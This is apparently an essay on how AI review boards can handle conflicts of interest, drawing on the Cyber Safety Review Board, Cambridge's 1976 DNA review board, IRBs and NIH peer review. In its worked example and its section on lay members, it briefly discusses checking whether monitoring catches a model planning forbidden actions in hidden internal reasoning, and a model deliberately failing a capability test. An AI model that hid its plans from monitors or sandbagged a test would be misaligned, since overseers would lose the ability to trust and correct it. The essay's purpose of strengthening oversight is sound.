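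CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ran the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that members had to sit out a review if they had a financial interest in it or if it examined products made by their employer or its competitors. Career ethics lawyers at DHS approved each decision. *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview with the board's chair, says that members also had to declare every asset and source of income, and couldn't pass on what they learned to their employers.

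The board's best-known review concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. DHS recused four of the board's members from the review. One was the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, who led security engineering at Google, a direct competitor of Microsoft. Eight officials and four people from outside government carried out the review.

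The board still received information from Google. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists Google, Amazon and Oracle among the 20 organizations that briefed the board. Silvers said the large cloud companies shared non-public information about their security, which showed the board what good practice looked like. The board found that other companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and it concluded that the breach was preventable.

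This is fairly good evidence that a board can exclude a competitor's employee from a decision and still learn from the competitor. But the review had advantages that an AI board might not have. After four recusals, the board still had twelve members, including cybersecurity leaders from the National Security Agency and the FBI. Microsoft also cooperated fully, which mattered because the board couldn't compel anyone to provide information.

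### Criticism of the board and its end

Tarah Wheeler, the head of a cybersecurity company, told the Senate hearing that the board's members had full-time jobs elsewhere and lacked the time and freedom for thorough investigations. Wheeler said that if air crash investigations worked the same way, the investigators would include Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer. Wheeler wanted an independent agency with full-time staff, and opposed requiring security clearances because they would shrink the pool of investigators.

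Technology companies disagreed about industry members. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for 80 companies, testified that some companies valued the broad view of threats that security firms have, while others feared that industry members would be biased against their competitors. Herr suggested a permanent core of full-time members, and substitutes with similar expertise for anyone who was recused. That would suit an AI board too, but only for subjects on which it could find a second expert.

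In March 2025 Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, complained that the public couldn't see how the Cyber Safety Review Board selected or recused its industry members. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he worried that executives might curry favor with CISA's director to get a seat that would let them investigate competitors. Companies might then refuse to share information with the board.

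Adkins's recusal shows that the board had a safeguard against this, but outsiders couldn't check how well it worked in other cases. The Microsoft report lists only members' current affiliations. It identifies Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review, as chairman of Silverado Policy Accelerator, but not as a co-founder of CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. DHS lawyers found no conflict for any of the twelve members. They may well have been right, but a published explanation would have made their decision easier to trust.

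A draft law from DHS (2023) would have barred outside members from any matter in which their employer had a financial interest. It would also have created a limited power to subpoena information, but only federal members could have voted to use it. An AI board could copy this voting rule so that a company's employee could never help force a rival to hand over documents.

Congress didn't pass the proposal, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members along with everyone on the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hack of American telephone networks. DHS described the dismissals as a way to cut costs, so they aren't evidence that mixing officials and industry experts had failed.

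*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board was still empty in November 2026. Members of Congress have introduced two bills to create a successor that would also investigate AI incidents. Senator Ed Markey's version would be independent and have subpoena power, while the bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act would put the new board inside CISA. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass them.

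### Recent lab employees as subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues propose a subcontractor role for recent lab employees, which also separates technical knowledge from responsibility for the result. The role is meant for cases where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. Unlike the lead auditor, these subcontractors could own shares in the company if they disclosed them. Any departure from the usual independence rules would need a prominent public explanation.

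Brundage and colleagues don't think the risk of the lead becoming a front is a decisive objection, because this could happen under any conflict rules. They rely on the lead's signature to reduce the risk.

This answer underestimates the problem. If a subcontractor with no conflict does all the work, the report has the wrong name on it but the judgment is still independent. But if the subcontractor left the company six months ago and still owns shares in it, a person with a conflict has effectively decided the result, and the rule has failed. The lead is also most likely to be a front when the subcontractor's knowledge is rarest. Signing the report gives the lead a reason to check the work, but a lead who can't follow the method has little choice but to accept the answer.

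A board that receives such an audit could question the lead without the subcontractor present. The lead should be able to explain which evidence the conclusion depends on and what result would have changed it. The board could also ask for the subcontractor's original answers, to see whether the lead tested them or copied them into the report. If the audit's conclusion depends on one conflicted person's answer that nobody else has checked, the lead should disclose that in the report.

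### An example: a competitor's engineer

Suppose Company A wants permission for a large training run. Its new method teaches a model to do much of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text. Company A says its monitoring tools can still detect when the model is planning something forbidden. Nobody on the board understands the method well enough to judge this claim, and the only outside expert is an engineer at Company B who has built something similar.

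This case is harder than the one Brundage and colleagues consider, because the engineer still works in the industry. Company B might gain from a delay, or from an approval if it hopes to use the same method, so the board can't assume that the engineer will be too harsh and adjust for that.

The board could hear the engineer as a witness and limit the questions.

| Question | May the engineer answer? | How others can check or decide |
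|---|---|---|
| How do methods of this kind work? | Yes | Compare the answer with published research and Company A's explanation |
| How could they go wrong? | Yes | Look for the same failures in a small model |
| Would Company A's monitoring detect those failures? | Yes, with reasons | Train a small model to fail on purpose and see whether the monitoring notices |
| What else should the board ask Company A for? | Yes | Staff reject requests that don't relate to a specific danger |
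| Is the remaining danger acceptable? | No | The board decides |
| Should the run be delayed? | No | The board decides |

The engineer doesn't need any of Company A's material to answer the first two questions. For the third, the board's staff could write a short description of the method and the monitoring, leaving out the model's size, training data, exact settings and planned release date. Company A could point out trade secrets in the description, but staff should ultimately decide what to include. Otherwise the company could remove details that would worry an expert. The engineer shouldn't see the model's weights, its code or the full test results.

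If a short description isn't enough, the board could use a "clean team", which Brundage and colleagues describe as a practice from company mergers. The team studies confidential material in an isolated digital environment and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The engineer might then have to spend months away from Company B's work on similar methods. This should be a last resort, because Company B would probably refuse and the engineer couldn't forget the material afterwards.

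Company B has secrets too, and the engineer's contract probably protects them. The board should ask which subjects the engineer can't discuss. Otherwise, members might take the engineer's silence about a danger as a sign that the danger doesn't exist.

The engineer should answer in writing before hearing about Company A's results, and the answers should be specific enough for someone else to test. For example, instead of writing that the monitoring looks weak, the engineer could predict that it will miss more forbidden plans as the model does more of its reasoning in numbers. A third-party evaluator could test that prediction on a small model without relying on the engineer's honesty.

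The board could also ask one of Company A's engineers, who has a reason to defend the method, the same questions. If both engineers identify the same weakness, it's probably real. If they disagree, the board can ask each what experiment would settle the question. The Cyber Safety Review Board could compare briefings from several cloud companies, which made it harder for any one company to mislead it. An AI review board with only two engineers to compare would have less protection, especially if both companies wanted the method approved.

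These checks are better at testing what the engineer tells the board than at revealing what the engineer leaves out. Tests on small models may also miss a problem that appears only at full scale. If the decision still depends on an answer that nobody can check, the board could approve the run only up to a certain size, then have its staff repeat the tests before allowing the run to continue.

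## The case for lay members

A board still has to decide whether a danger is worth accepting when nobody can check an answer. Supporters of lay members want people from outside the field to help make that decision.

Lay members are also easy to find, since almost any adult could fill the role and most adults don't owe their careers to an AI company. *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, made a similar argument about biologists during the 1970s dispute over genetic engineering. Scientists whose careers depend on exploiting discoveries quickly can gain publications, appointments and a way into business, so their personal benefits and risks may differ from those of most working people.

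Outsiders may also question things that specialists take for granted. The scientists who first wrote safety rules for genetic research concentrated on what happened inside laboratories. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a board of residents to examine this research, and it reconvened the board in 1980 when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the board also considered the sewers. Many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen said it would sterilize its waste before releasing it.

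A third argument is that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal rules. Even if those people were wrong about the dangers, a board of professionals could easily misjudge what the public would accept.

Lay people can have a stake in the result too. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, fiercely criticized genetic research in 1976, but by 1982 he wanted the jobs and taxes it would bring. The head of one biotechnology company recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at a public hearing but said he wanted the company in the city. A lay member of an AI board might fear losing a job to AI or have a pension invested in AI companies, but one decision about one model would rarely have much effect on that job or pension.

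### The lay seat on American ethics boards

American rules already require IRBs to include outsiders. According to the American Association of University Professors' *IRB Final Report*, a board must have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in a nonscientific field and at least one who has no other tie to the institution. This wording would let one person meet both requirements, so a board of five could have only one outsider.

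The scoping review by Tumilty and colleagues suggests that such members have limited influence. Most concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists' opinions about the rest of the study. Several studies found that physicians and scientists dominated the discussion. In a British study, some members couldn't say clearly whether they counted as experts or lay people.

Lay members don't necessarily see themselves as speaking for the people in a study. In a 1986 survey, they ranked that responsibility fairly low. Some are also less independent than their title suggests, because universities recruit people they already know, including retired doctors and scientists.

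These findings describe what lay members do and how they see their role. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of how membership affects a board's decisions, so there is little evidence that a lay seat makes those decisions better or worse. Lay members may be sensible to concentrate on the consent form, since its readers will be lay people. But a proposal for an AI training run would normally have no consent form, so a lay member might have nothing to review with confidence.

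Community advisory boards are groups of local people whom researchers consult about studies in their community. The most useful finding for AI boards is that members of these groups saw themselves as experts on their community and its experiences, while non-scientists on ethics boards saw themselves as people without expertise. The difference may come partly from how ethics boards define the role, because "non-scientist" describes only what a member lacks.

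An AI board could instead appoint people for something they know. A Reddit moderator would have told the Zurich committee that the forum banned AI-generated comments. The board might choose someone who maintains a hospital's computers to review tests of a model's hacking ability. That person wouldn't need to know how to train a model, and would have a clear reason to speak up because they would have to deal with a break-in.

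### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The strongest evidence for lay review comes from the Cambridge board's first investigation. It concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this work at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Some Harvard biologists objected, and scientists disagreed about whether organisms carrying recombinant DNA could escape and infect people.

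The city council held hearings in June and July 1976, then banned the research for three months and later extended the ban to six. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because it would be "extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views".

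Sullivan named nine residents, whom Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, listed:

- the city's health commissioner
- a physician certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun on the staff of a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor who had chaired its health committee
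- a member of a neighborhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a program in social and environmental policy at Tufts University.

None of the members had experience in biology research, according to a June 2026 article in Cambridge Day. Sullivan used the word loosely when he called them all laymen. The physician knew how infections spread, and the engineer was used to judging whether a structure was safe.

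Krimsky was a different kind of exception, since Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People, which had criticized the research. He also became a historian of the dispute. *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 article about how historians recorded it, notes that reviewers criticized his book as biased. Accounts of the board's success that depend on his work deserve some caution.

### How the board worked and what it decided

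The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, and it could ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees.

The board's members met twice a week for about four months. They ran the inquiry like a jury trial, questioning experts on both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. By the time the board reported in January 1977, it had eight members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, chaired it.

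The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's safety guidelines, with some additions. Most importantly, it wanted all P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survived outside a laboratory. It also wanted health monitoring for researchers. In February the council unanimously turned almost all the recommendations into law, with even Vellucci in favor. The new rules banned work that needed the highest level of containment and created a city committee to oversee the universities. They also gave laboratory technicians, who would be among the first people exposed in an accident, a place on the universities' safety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

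Scientists on both sides praised the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, as saying that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the rule on bacteria was strict enough for P4 experiments.

Hayes said the board took that rule from a University of Michigan study, and that it added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". This was a reasonable way for lay people to handle a technical question. They found a safeguard that experts had already proposed and asked how much trouble it would be, instead of trying to calculate how long bacteria would survive in a drain.

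### How much Cambridge proves

The Cambridge board approved research that turned out to be safe. Recombinant DNA work has caused no known public health crisis there or elsewhere in the fifty years since. A panel of geneticists would probably have approved the research too. The case therefore shows that residents can reach a sensible decision that both sides respect, but not that they would have found a hidden danger.

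The board's standard of proof is also hard to reconcile with its decision to allow the research. Scheffler writes that the board wanted the work proven safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", but *One city's concern*, a 1977 press report, said the board had concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. In practice, it seems to have accepted some uncertainty in return for extra precautions.

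George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the research at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism, and dealt almost entirely with accidents. The board's instructions likewise concerned containment, monitoring and accidents. Lay members may notice what specialists overlook, but they can also adopt the specialists' definition of the problem.

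Caution had drawbacks. After the law passed, David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at MIT, complained that it forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. The Harvard laboratory never did any P3 work, because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time the building was ready. A frontier AI company would object even more strongly to a six-month ban, especially if its competitors could carry on.

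### Why it worked better than a single lay seat

On an IRB, a lay member usually sits among scientists who can settle a technical point before the lay member has understood it. In Cambridge, the scientists were witnesses, so they had to persuade the members and then leave the decision to them, as expert witnesses do at the European Medicines Agency.

The ban gave scientists a strong reason to explain themselves, since the city was unlikely to let them resume work if the board couldn't understand their case. At the first council hearing, Vellucci had told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its abbreviations, because most people in the room were lay people (the recording is in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*). A lone lay member who asks the same of a busy committee risks looking slow.

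The members also knew that their job was to represent and protect the residents of the city where an accident would happen, and they lived there themselves. They wrote in their report that fear of universities losing money or researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations". This is the board's own account, but it's believable because none of the members' careers seems to have depended on the research.

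AI boards would find it harder to choose representatives, because a model that escapes and attacks computers could have victims in any country. No small group of lay members can represent everyone, so a board might do better to pick people from organizations that an accident would probably hit, such as hospitals, banks and power companies.

### Questions for lay members and questions for specialists

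In the earlier example, Company A says its monitoring can detect forbidden plans in a model that reasons in internal numbers. Lay members could judge several parts of that case.

Lay members could ask who would suffer if the monitoring failed, and whether those people would gain anything from the project. They could also check whether the company's explanation is consistent. If Company A says that its tools can read the model's plans but also that nobody can translate the numbers, a lay member can notice the apparent contradiction and insist on an answer. A false explanation can still be consistent, so this check catches muddle and evasion more reliably than mistakes.

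Lay members may be better than specialists at deciding whether a conflict of interest is tolerable. In a field where many people have worked for the same few companies, a reviewer's old job at one of them can seem normal. A lay member is more likely to ask how it would look to the public.

Lay members can't judge whether a test would have detected a dangerous capability. Suppose a model fails to break into a practice network. It may lack the skill, it may have had too little time or poor tools, or it may have recognized the test and held back. A lay member could learn about these possibilities in an afternoon, but judging which is likely takes experience with models.

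The two kinds of question overlap, because whether a danger is acceptable depends on how likely it is. Technical members should therefore estimate the likelihood first, in writing, and record any disagreement among them. The whole board could then vote on whether to accept the risk. Lay members would still depend on the estimate, but they would know how uncertain it was.

### What lay members need

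Tumilty and colleagues argue that lay members need training but, more importantly, support so that others ask for their views and listen to them. A board could start by giving them several seats. If three or four of ten members are lay people, one who is lost can say so without being the only lay person there, and the chair can ask the lay members to speak before the specialists.

Lay members should also hear from experts who disagree. That was easy in Cambridge, where Harvard biologists publicly opposed their own university's laboratory. Researchers inside an AI company may have signed agreements that stop them from criticizing an unreleased model, and outside critics may never have seen it. The board would need a rule that lets a company's employees give evidence in private without punishment. Cambridge Day reported that the scientists who supported the research had both the more polished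 argument and the better data. Lay members need someone who can tell them when a company's argument is polished but lacks the data to support it.

To do that, lay members need their own adviser, whom the board pays and the company can't choose. The adviser would explain the evidence and suggest questions but not vote. This requires one independent specialist instead of a panel. However, lay members could come to rely on the adviser as heavily as IRB members rely on scientists. Inviting a second specialist to challenge the adviser on the most important points would reduce that risk.

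Time is the hardest thing to provide. The Cambridge board spent 100 hours on one question, and no AI board could do that for every model or experiment. Lay members would be more useful in setting rules for a class of work, such as which hacking tests may run on a computer with internet access and who must be warned beforehand. Specialists could then apply those rules to each case and bring back any that the rules don't cover.

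## How many qualified reviewers remain once conflicts are removed

Even a mostly lay board needs a few specialists without disqualifying conflicts of interest. How strict its conflict rules can be depends on how many qualified people there are. No one seems to have published a count of people able to review frontier AI, with or without conflicts, so any estimate has to start from indirect figures.

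### Where new AI PhDs go

Hatheway wrote that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, but didn't cite a source. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share in the United States and Canada at 65% in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. The report's percentages leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other kind of work. Including them lowers the 2024 figure to about 63%.

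Companies still hire about as many new AI PhDs as before, with 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024. The number going to universities rose from 79 to 145 over those years, while nine went to government.

The data come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments about their graduates. The 2025 results cover all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. Among graduates of American universities whose jobs the survey recorded, 61.7% went into industry. The jobs of 578 of the 2,093 graduates are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%. Among departments that have reported every year since 2020, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, so the move toward universities may already be over.

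Even complete data wouldn't show how many experts have conflicts, because the survey counts even a job at a bank as industry, and a professor may depend on an AI company's money. The survey also records only the first job after a PhD, when few people are ready to review a training run, and it misses engineers who never did a PhD.

### Safety researchers and evaluators

The EA Crux Project wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* puts the number of full-time AI safety workers in 2025 at about 1,100, with around 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. These figures come from a tally of organizations that call themselves AI safety groups, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. The tally put only 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, which is probably too low, and it left out academics who do similar work under another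 name. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, estimates more broadly that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at labs and universities. Neither estimate shows how many of these people could judge a company's evidence.

Staff numbers at the main evaluators show how many people do this work now, but exclude others who could do it. The UK's AI Security Institute is by far the largest, with more than 100 technical staff. METR had 35 employees in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider interview. In November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff, excluding its leaders.

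A few large reviews could occupy a staff of that size. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices to examine its systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six companies in the White House accord wanted the same arrangement, they would need 36 people, one more than METR had on staff in August.

### How the pool varies by task

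Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These subjects require different experts, who are much easier to find outside AI companies for some subjects than for others.

Governance is probably the easiest field in which to find reviewers without conflicts. Of the 489 governance and policy staff in the 2025 tally, only 20 worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But the tally also included campaigners for a pause in AI development, whose views a company could reasonably call an intellectual conflict.

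A board could recruit biological risk specialists from universities and public health laboratories, where many have never worked for an AI company. It could recruit information security specialists from banks, intelligence agencies and contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi. Some security specialists would still have conflicts because they work for Google or Microsoft, or sell to them.

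Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to staff. The tally listed about 120 researchers at groups that specialize in it, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at the startup Goodfire. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, more than half of those interpretability researchers were at Anthropic or a company it partly owns.

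The pool of qualified reviewers without conflicts is probably smallest for new training methods, because sometimes only the company's own engineers have used them. A board could have dozens of candidates to review a company's security but none to review its next training run.

### Which ties count

The number of eligible reviewers also depends on how a board defines a disqualifying tie. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires that the company under review not control the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that it doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. On their medical guideline panels, a member with ties to the maker of a competing product can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

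An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a board needs three specialists for each case and knows of six. Each has a 40% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given company, and all ties are independent.

If only ties to the company under review count, each specialist has a 60% chance of being eligible. The chance that exactly *k* of the six are eligible is C(6, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(6−*k*), where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from six. The board is short of reviewers if it has none, one or two:

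- none: 0.4^6 = 0.004
- one: 6 × 0.6 × 0.4^5 = 0.037
- two: 15 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^4 = 0.138

These add up to 0.179, so the board would have fewer than three eligible specialists in about 18% of cases.

If a tie to any of six companies disqualifies a specialist, the chance that a given specialist is eligible is 0.6^6, or about 4.7%. Replacing 0.6 with 0.047 and 0.4 with 0.953 in the formula gives a chance of about three in four that no specialists are eligible, and only about 0.2% that three or more are.

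Finding more people helps much more under the milder rule. Two extra specialists would cut the risk of a shortage from 18% to 5%. Under the strict rule, they would raise the chance of having three only from 0.2% to 0.5%, and the board would need a list of about 64 specialists to end up with three on average.

### When ties are correlated

In practice, reviewers' ties aren't independent of one another, because many people in the field know each other and have worked in the same places. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff.

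Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Christiano has also headed AI safety at CAISI, so the couple has had ties to an evaluator, a government tester and a company.

Correlation can ease or worsen a shortage. In each row of this table, the average chance of a tie to any one company is still 40%.

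| How the ties are spread | Chance of three or more eligible, counting only the reviewed company | Chance of three or more eligible, counting all six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 82% | 0.2% |
| Mostly among three of the specialists, who each have a 75% chance of a tie to any company, compared with 5% for the other three | 94% | 40% |
| Across the whole group, so that either all six have a tie to a company or none do | 60% | 5% |

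If the same few people have most of the ties, a strict rule excludes fewer reviewers. But the reviewers who remain may have fewer ties because they know less about current methods, so the 40% could overstate how many qualified reviewers are left.

If all the specialists have the same ties, they can all be disqualified by a single conflict, such as a company's investment in the organization where they work. A board can reduce this risk by choosing specialists from several organizations with different funders.

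### Ways to find more reviewers

Training can enlarge the pool, but slowly. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers keeps promising candidates out of the field. More courses won't produce many reviewers if the graduates have nobody to supervise them on the job.

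Higher pay may not solve the government's shortage either. 金融界 reported that METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, more than two and a half times the top of the UK institute's usual range. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow but couldn't find enough people. This weakens the case for doubling government salaries, though better pay might still persuade current staff to stay.

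Former lab employees already have the experience. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start METR. In September, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were moving into independent safety research, and both chose METR. Benton (2026) said in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped in a race to build superintelligence. Some of them might welcome a job on a review board. Retired researchers are probably scarcer because frontier AI is a young field.

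A strict rule on past employment would rule out many of these reviewers. Benton could immediately review every company except Anthropic if only ties to the company under review counted, but couldn't review any of them if a recent job at any one counted. Bak-Coleman noted that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months. That period is reasonable for disclosure, but an AI board that used it to exclude people would be going back to December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and would lose nearly everyone who had worked at a frontier company since then.

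Foreign experts would also enlarge the pool, although many couldn't get security clearance. In the United States, a citizens-only rule would exclude many people who trained and work there. According to CRA, American departments awarded at least half of their 2025 computer science PhDs to nonresidents, and about 93% of new computing PhDs with a known location took their first job in the country. Curi reported that Elon Musk has suggested American and Chinese labs review each other's models. That would add plenty of expertise, but nearly every reviewer would work for a competitor.

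People from related fields could start sooner than students. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. An experienced security tester or statistician would probably notice those gaps without having worked at a lab. They would still need help from someone who knows how language models behave, for example to recognize that a model may have failed a test on purpose. A board could pair each outside specialist with one of these language model experts, who are the scarcest, so that they could cover more cases.

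### AI tools used by reviewers

AI could help a small group of reviewers do more, for example by searching thousands of test transcripts for signs that a model had hidden something. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using it to summarize or analyze material a company considers too sensitive to share directly. But AI may not reduce the need for senior reviewers. MATS Research found that automation was raising the standard human researchers have to meet.

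The most capable AI tools come from the companies a board would review. METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to pay for them or do less work. A review board could avoid this dependence by paying the normal price and keeping accounts with several companies.

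Paying for the tool wouldn't remove the other conflicts. If Company A's model helps review Company A, the company might be able to read the reviewers' questions and learn what they suspect. The tool may also have the same flaws as the model under review, especially if Company A trained them in similar ways, and could miss the behavior the board is looking for.

If the reviewers use Company B's model instead, they might have to send Company A's secrets to a competitor's servers. Company B would also gain if its model exaggerated the danger, although deliberate bias could hurt the company if anyone discovered it.

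For the most sensitive material, a board could run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers. No company would see the questions or documents, but the model might be less capable than the best commercial ones. For less sensitive material, the board could use tools from two companies and have a person examine any disagreement. The board should name the tools in its report and disclose who paid for them.

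The board should also test each tool by planting known problems in the documents and counting how many it finds. This would reveal weakness or bias whatever the cause, but only for the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the material the tool marked as harmless.

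## Does a conflict harm judgment more than expertise helps it?

When a board can't find enough experts without conflicts, it has to choose between a reviewer who understands the work but has a tie to it and one who has no tie but understands it less well. The right choice depends on how much the tie biases the first reviewer's advice and how much the second would miss. The economist Danielle Li measured both effects among NIH reviewers. In drug regulation, researchers have mostly measured only the effect of ties.

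### A model of advice from a biased expert

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used a simple model to separate the effects of expertise and bias. A committee must decide whether to fund a proposal whose true quality, Q*, nobody can observe. If it rejects the proposal, it can spend the money on something else worth U. The average proposal is worth less than U, so a committee with no advice would reject everything.

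A reviewer gets an imperfect reading of Q* and recommends funding or rejection. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area (an insider) gets a more precise reading than an outsider. But the insider also gains a private benefit, B, whenever the committee funds the proposal, whatever its quality. The benefit might be more attention for the insider's field.

The outsider recommends a proposal if its expected quality is above U. The insider's threshold is only U − B, so the insider also recommends some proposals that the committee would rather reject. The committee knows about the tie but still follows the insider's advice as long as the recommended proposals are worth more than U on average. Once B is too large for that, the advice is no longer useful and the committee rejects every proposal.

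Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and U is 60. The insider always sees the true quality. The outsider sees it half the time and a random number from 0 to 100 the other half, without knowing which. The outsider's best estimate is halfway between the number they see and the overall average of 50, so it exceeds 60 only when that number is above 70.

| Reviewer | Share of proposals recommended | Their average quality | Average gain per proposal reviewed |
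|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 30% | 67.5 | 2.3 |
| Insider, B = 0 | 40% | 80 | 8.0 |
| Insider, B = 20 | 60% | 70 | 6.0 |
| Insider, B = 35 | 75% | 62.5 | 1.9 |
| Insider, B = 40 | 80% | 60 | 0 |

The gain is the share recommended multiplied by how far the average quality of those recommended exceeds 60. The insider's gain is 8 − B²/200. A moderately biased insider is much more useful than an honest outsider, and the outsider is better only when B exceeds about 34. When B is above 40, the insider's gain is negative, so the committee should ignore the insider.

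A reviewer who sees the applicant as a competitor has a negative B. When B is −20, the insider recommends only proposals above 80. The gain is again 6, this time because the committee loses good proposals instead of funding weak ones.

In the model, the committee knows how biased its adviser is. A real committee has to guess, so it could keep following an insider whose bias has passed the limit.

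### What Li found at the NIH

Li tested the idea on nearly 100,000 applications for the NIH's main research grants. Li treated an application as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years, and measured quality by citations to articles that applicants published on the same topic within a year of the review. Applicants had usually done much of the research before applying, so even rejected applicants tended to publish it.

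Reviewers may cite an applicant's work simply because it is good. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work the same number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were regular ("permanent") rather than temporary members of the study section. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an early draft (Li 2013), reports that the two kinds of members have similar scientific records but that permanent members have more influence.

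Li's published estimates show both effects. Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra permanent member close to the applicant, regardless of quality, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. Permanent members were also better at telling good applications in their area from weak ones. An increase in quality of one standard deviation raised the chance of funding by 1.6 points for an applicant close to one permanent member, but by only 0.7 points for an applicant close to one temporary member.

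Li then simulated what the NIH would have funded if its committees had treated applicants close to permanent members the same as other applicants. In the simulation, about 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded work received about 3% fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes this drop as the loss in quality from excluding reviewers closely linked to applicants.

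A 3% loss is a reason not to exclude these reviewers, but the NIH would lose fairly little by excluding them if it had another reason to. Li's published paper concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Citations don't measure all of those harms. For example, Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. Citations may also overstate the value of insiders' work, since a fashionable field can produce many of them even if its work isn't especially valuable.

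### Closeness without money

The tie in Li's study is intellectual. A reviewer who had cited an applicant didn't necessarily know the applicant and wouldn't earn money if the NIH approved the grant. The NIH's conflict rules had also removed most reviewers with closer ties. The 3% figure therefore can't justify letting a company's shareholder or consultant review its models.

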